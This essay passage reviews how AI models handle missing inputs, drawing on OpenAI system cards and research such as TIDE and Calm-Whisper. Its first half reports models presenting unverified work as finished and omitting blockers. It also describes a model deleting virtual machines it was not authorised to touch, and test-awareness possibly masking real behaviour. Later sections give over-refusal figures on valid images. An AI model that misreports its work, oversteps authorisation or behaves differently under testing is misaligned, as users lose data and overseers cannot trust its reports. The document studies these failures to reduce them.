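OpenAI appears not to have published a missing-image score for its later models, so outsiders can't tell from its reports whether the problem in GPT-5.2 went away. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) instead estimates deception from ordinary use. OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. This method gives a better picture of what a typical user will see, but it is poor at detecting changes in how a model handles missing inputs, which are rare in ordinary use.

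The GPT-5.4 card reports a test of health conversations in which GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2. It was more precise when it had enough context, but worse at asking for more when information might be missing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports some higher and some lower rates of misbehaviour than GPT-5.4's in ordinary conversations. OpenAI later used a simulation to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and conceal uncertainty about 10% less often. These predictions are rough because the simulation's estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5 when OpenAI checked them against real GPT-5.5 traffic. That error is about the size of the larger predicted improvement, though some of it should cancel out when both models go through the same simulation.

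The GPT-5.6 card gives more detail on how a report gets lost. In one test with unreliable tools, OpenAI reviewed cases missed by a monitor that read only the model's reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol had detected that its tools were unavailable. It often treated the failure as temporary, looked for a workaround, or even planned to disclose the problem, but its final reply could still present unverified work as done. Better detection would not have helped in cases like these, because the model had already detected the failure.

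OpenAI found a more damaging example while monitoring its own staff's use of its models. A user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. When the model could not find those names where it looked, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed working files. The user found out only afterwards, and the model later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone.

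The next major model did much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the search tool is unavailable for a task that would normally require a web search. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge this in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. It also misrepresented its coding work four times as often. OpenAI ran these tests without the standard instructions that its products include to prevent such deception, so users may see lower rates.

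There are two reasons for caution about the tenfold improvement. First, an unavailable search tool is easy to notice. Second, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to suspect that it is being tested, and a model that suspects a test may report problems more carefully than it would in ordinary use. In a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI doesn't report whether such suspicion affected the search test.

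In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called Blocker Deception, which OpenAI had already listed in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two related models.

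An omission of this kind is harder to catch than a false claim. If an agent analyses three of four files and accurately describes what it found in them, every sentence in its reply may be true, so a reader who doesn't know about the fourth file can't find the omission by checking those sentences. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, so the company still relies partly on a prompt after more than a year of training against this behaviour.

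### Pairing bad images with a refusal

OpenAI publishes little about its training, so outsiders can't tell which part of it worked. Ahmed and colleagues describe their two-stage method, TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), in enough detail to examine each part.

The first stage trains the projector, the part of a vision-language model that converts an image into a form the language model can use. For each question, the projector receives the correct image and four incorrect ones, and training pushes the correct image to match the question best. If *s*<sub>0</sub> is the similarity between the question and the correct image, and *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>4</sub> are the similarities for the others, the loss is

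−ln [ e<sup>*s*<sub>0</sub>/0.2</sup> / (e<sup>*s*<sub>0</sub>/0.2</sup> + … + e<sup>*s*<sub>4</sub>/0.2</sup>) ].

If all five images match equally well, the loss is ln 5, or 1.61. If the correct image has a similarity of 0.5 and the others have 0.1 each, the loss falls to 0.43. The model doesn't see any answers during this stage.

The second stage trains the language model through a small set of added weights. Each of 3,000 questions appears four times:

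1. with its valid image, where the target is the normal answer;
2. with a black image, where the target is a reply that the image is blank;
3. with a wrong image from the same domain, such as another patient's chest X-ray;
4. with a wrong image from a different domain, such as a scanned document in place of an X-ray.

For both kinds of wrong image, the target is a reply that the image does not show what the question asks about.

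The researchers trained ten models in 15 training runs and tested them on 1,000 new questions. Before training, mirage rates on blank and wrong images ranged from 45.0% to 88.2%. Afterwards, they ranged from 2.9% to 18.1%, and the rate fell in every run. The judge tended to overcount mirages compared with human labels, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

The improvement varied greatly with the kind of fault. These are averages over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

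| Image | What the table counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different domain | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same domain | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Valid | False abstentions | 2.6% | 14.8% |

A model can recognise a blank image without reading the question, and a document in place of an X-ray is nearly as obvious. To reject another patient's X-ray, it has to find a detail in the question that the X-ray contradicts, and often there isn't one. Mirages remained most common for chest X-rays, where the automatic check of whether the image matched the question had also failed.

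Larger models in the Qwen2.5-VL family needed less correction. Before training, the mirage rate was 38.6% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 28.1% for the 72-billion-parameter model. TIDE reduced both rates to about 10%.

The trained model was also much less sensitive to the prompt's wording. Telling the original model to answer directly had doubled its mirage rate, but the same instruction raised the TIDE model's rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%. This is encouraging given GPT-5.2's trouble with strict formats, although a model told to answer directly can still refuse in a sentence, which "Only output an integer" does not allow.

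### The cost in refused images

False abstention on valid images ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The runs differed only in their seed, the starting point for the random choices made during training. The runs with the fewest mirages had the most false abstentions.

InternVL3-8B is the clearest example. Its first run had a mirage rate of 13.5% and declined 6.2% of valid images. Its second run had the lowest mirage rate in the study, 2.9%, but declined 44.3% of valid images. Its accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% before training to 35.9% in that run.

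Developers can adjust the balance between false abstentions and mirages after training by lowering the score the model gives to the first word of a refusal. In one run, this reduced false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% and raised the mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. When the researchers adjusted two of the runs to the same false abstention rate, the mirage rates differed by less than three percentage points. The runs therefore differ more in how readily the model declines to answer than in how well it tells good images from bad ones.

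For the mole service, how much these drawbacks matter depends heavily on how rarely photographs are lost. If 200 of 10,000 photographs fail to upload, a model that wrongly abstains on 3.5% to 25.0% of good photographs would refuse about 340 to 2,450 of them. The simple pixel check described earlier would refuse only about 90, so this kind of training is mainly worth considering for wrong images.

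A separate detector can match TIDE's mirage rate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B when wrong and blank images are counted together. But a detector can only discard answers, while training can also improve them. In one comparison, TIDE training, a SigLIP image-matching check and a probe of the model's internal activity each reduced mirages to about 5% or 6%. The untrained model answered 55.2% of questions with valid images correctly. That fell to 40.2% when the probe was added and 38.4% when the SigLIP check was added, while the TIDE-trained model answered 45.4% correctly.

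### Which training examples mattered

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the second stage with different combinations of examples. The first three columns of figures give mirage rates.

| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same domain | Wrong, different domain | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Valid and blank | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
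| Valid and wrong, same domain | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Valid images with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

Training on blank images taught a model to report them perfectly, with no false abstentions, but barely improved its reporting of wrong images. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images also helped little. The model needed examples that paired a bad image with a refusal, and mostly needed separate examples for each kind of bad image. Randomly chosen wrong images worked about as well as the structured selection.

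The training carried over much better to new subjects. When the researchers left one of the ten domains out of training and then tested on it, the mirage rate averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% when training covered every domain. On MMStar, an outside benchmark with bad images chosen differently, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy on valid images hardly changed. A developer who wants a model to report a certain fault should therefore include examples of that fault in the training data, but may not need examples from every subject.

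The training transferred to some extent to blur, a fault outside the training set. As the researchers increased the blur on valid images, the share that one version of the model declined rose from 22.2% to 74.8%. The value of this depends on how many of the blurred images were still readable.

The first stage seems to have contributed little. Alone, without an added check to reject bad images, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. The second stage alone reached a rate of 7.3% on MMStar, close to the 5.2% for both stages together. TIDE's benefit comes mainly from showing the model bad images and training it to decline them.

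This also limits what the paper's mathematics can explain. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a certain loss rules out models that ignore the image. That loss compares how probable the correct answer is with each candidate image. The first stage compares how closely each image matches the question, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. When the researchers trained with the theorem's loss, mirages stayed near their original level. A model can make full use of the images it receives and still invent one when none arrives, probably because its response to a blank image cancels out of that loss and so isn't affected by training.

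### Teaching a speech recogniser to write nothing

In *Calm-Whisper* (2025), Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues retrained only a small part of Whisper to try to make it leave the transcript empty when nobody speaks. They worked on the decoder, which writes the text. Its attention heads determine which of the words already written influence the next one.

The researchers switched these heads off one at a time and measured how much text Whisper large-v3 still invented for recordings of city noise. Three of the 20 heads accounted for more than 75% of the invented text. The researchers then retrained those three heads on audio without speech. Invented text on such audio fell by more than 80%, while the error rate on recordings of people reading books aloud rose by less than 0.1%.

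That result is better than those of methods that make Whisper output less text in general, but clear, continuous reading is a lenient test of how much real speech a model misses. The earlier Malaysian version of Whisper mostly missed short phrases and repeated speech. A test with whispered speech, single words and long pauses would show more reliably whether Calm-Whisper has the same problem.

An empty transcript is also ambiguous. It is correct for a silent room, but a reader would see the same thing if the microphone had failed during a conversation. Training a recogniser to output nothing when it receives no speech stops it from inventing words, but the system needs a separate message to show that the audio was lost.

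### Training a model to do without the input

Other methods start from the same situation as TIDE but train the model to answer without the missing input. In random input removal, also called modality dropout, developers blank out an input in some training examples but keep the usual correct answer as the target. *ModDrop* (Neverova and colleagues, 2016) applied this to a system that recognised gestures from several channels, including video and sound. After training with randomly dropped channels, the system could give useful predictions from whichever ones remained.

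Random removal differs from TIDE in the reply the model is trained to give. Suppose a training example contains a message about a mole and a blanked-out photograph, and the original photograph showed a harmless mole. TIDE trains the model to reply that the image is blank, while random removal trains it to reply "harmless". If random removal succeeds, the model makes better use of the message and answers more accurately without a photograph, but it isn't trained to tell the user that the photograph is missing.

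In the service with 10,000 photographs and 200 failed uploads, better training might raise accuracy without a photograph from 50% to 90%, which would reduce the wrong answers among those 200 users from 100 to 20. But all 200 would still receive an answer that appears to be based on a photograph, and the failure would be harder to detect because users would complain less and a removal test would change fewer answers.

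A more refined approach has the model predict a stand-in for the missing image from its other inputs, then use the stand-in to answer. The aim can be to improve calibration as well as accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as its stated confidence implies, for example 90% of the time when it is 90% confident.

A stand-in can hurt or help calibration, depending on how the model uses it. Say 90% of the moles that fit a message are harmless. A model that imagines a single typical mole and treats it as real might answer "harmless" with 98% confidence, as it would with a clear photograph. If it considers the whole range of moles that fit the message, it should answer with 90% confidence. Training on such cases favours the second model. Its average loss is 0.325, as in the earlier mole example, whereas the overconfident model's is

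−0.9 × ln 0.98 − 0.1 × ln 0.02 = 0.409.

The calibrated figure gives a more accurate chance of error, but it doesn't show where the error might come from. A model could be 90% confident that a mole is harmless because it examined a slightly blurred photograph, or because it received no photograph and most moles are harmless. In the first case, the user might see a doctor to be safe, while in the second they only need to attach the photograph again.

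The calibration also depends on photographs going missing at random. If uploads fail mostly for worrying moles, 90% would be far too confident. Removing photographs at random in training will not reproduce this pattern, so a developer would need examples of real failed uploads to correct for it.

### When a better substitute is acceptable

Training a model to work without its main input is most useful when stopping would be worse than continuing. A car that loses its camera view at full speed has to keep steering while the driver takes over, and a driving policy trained to drive without its camera might do this better. But it would also hold the lane more steadily, so the driver would be less likely to notice the problem and would depend more on a separate alert.

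Switching to another input without an alert is easier to defend when the remaining inputs contain the same information. If two cameras cover the same stretch of road and one fails, the other may be enough for the moment, but someone should still learn of the fault before the second camera fails.

The two kinds of training can also be combined, so that a model learns to answer from the message while stating that no photograph arrived. TIDE's target replies only decline to answer, but a developer could replace them with replies of this kind. Alternatively, the model could just give its best guess and the harness could add the warning, since ordinary code can often detect a missing file.
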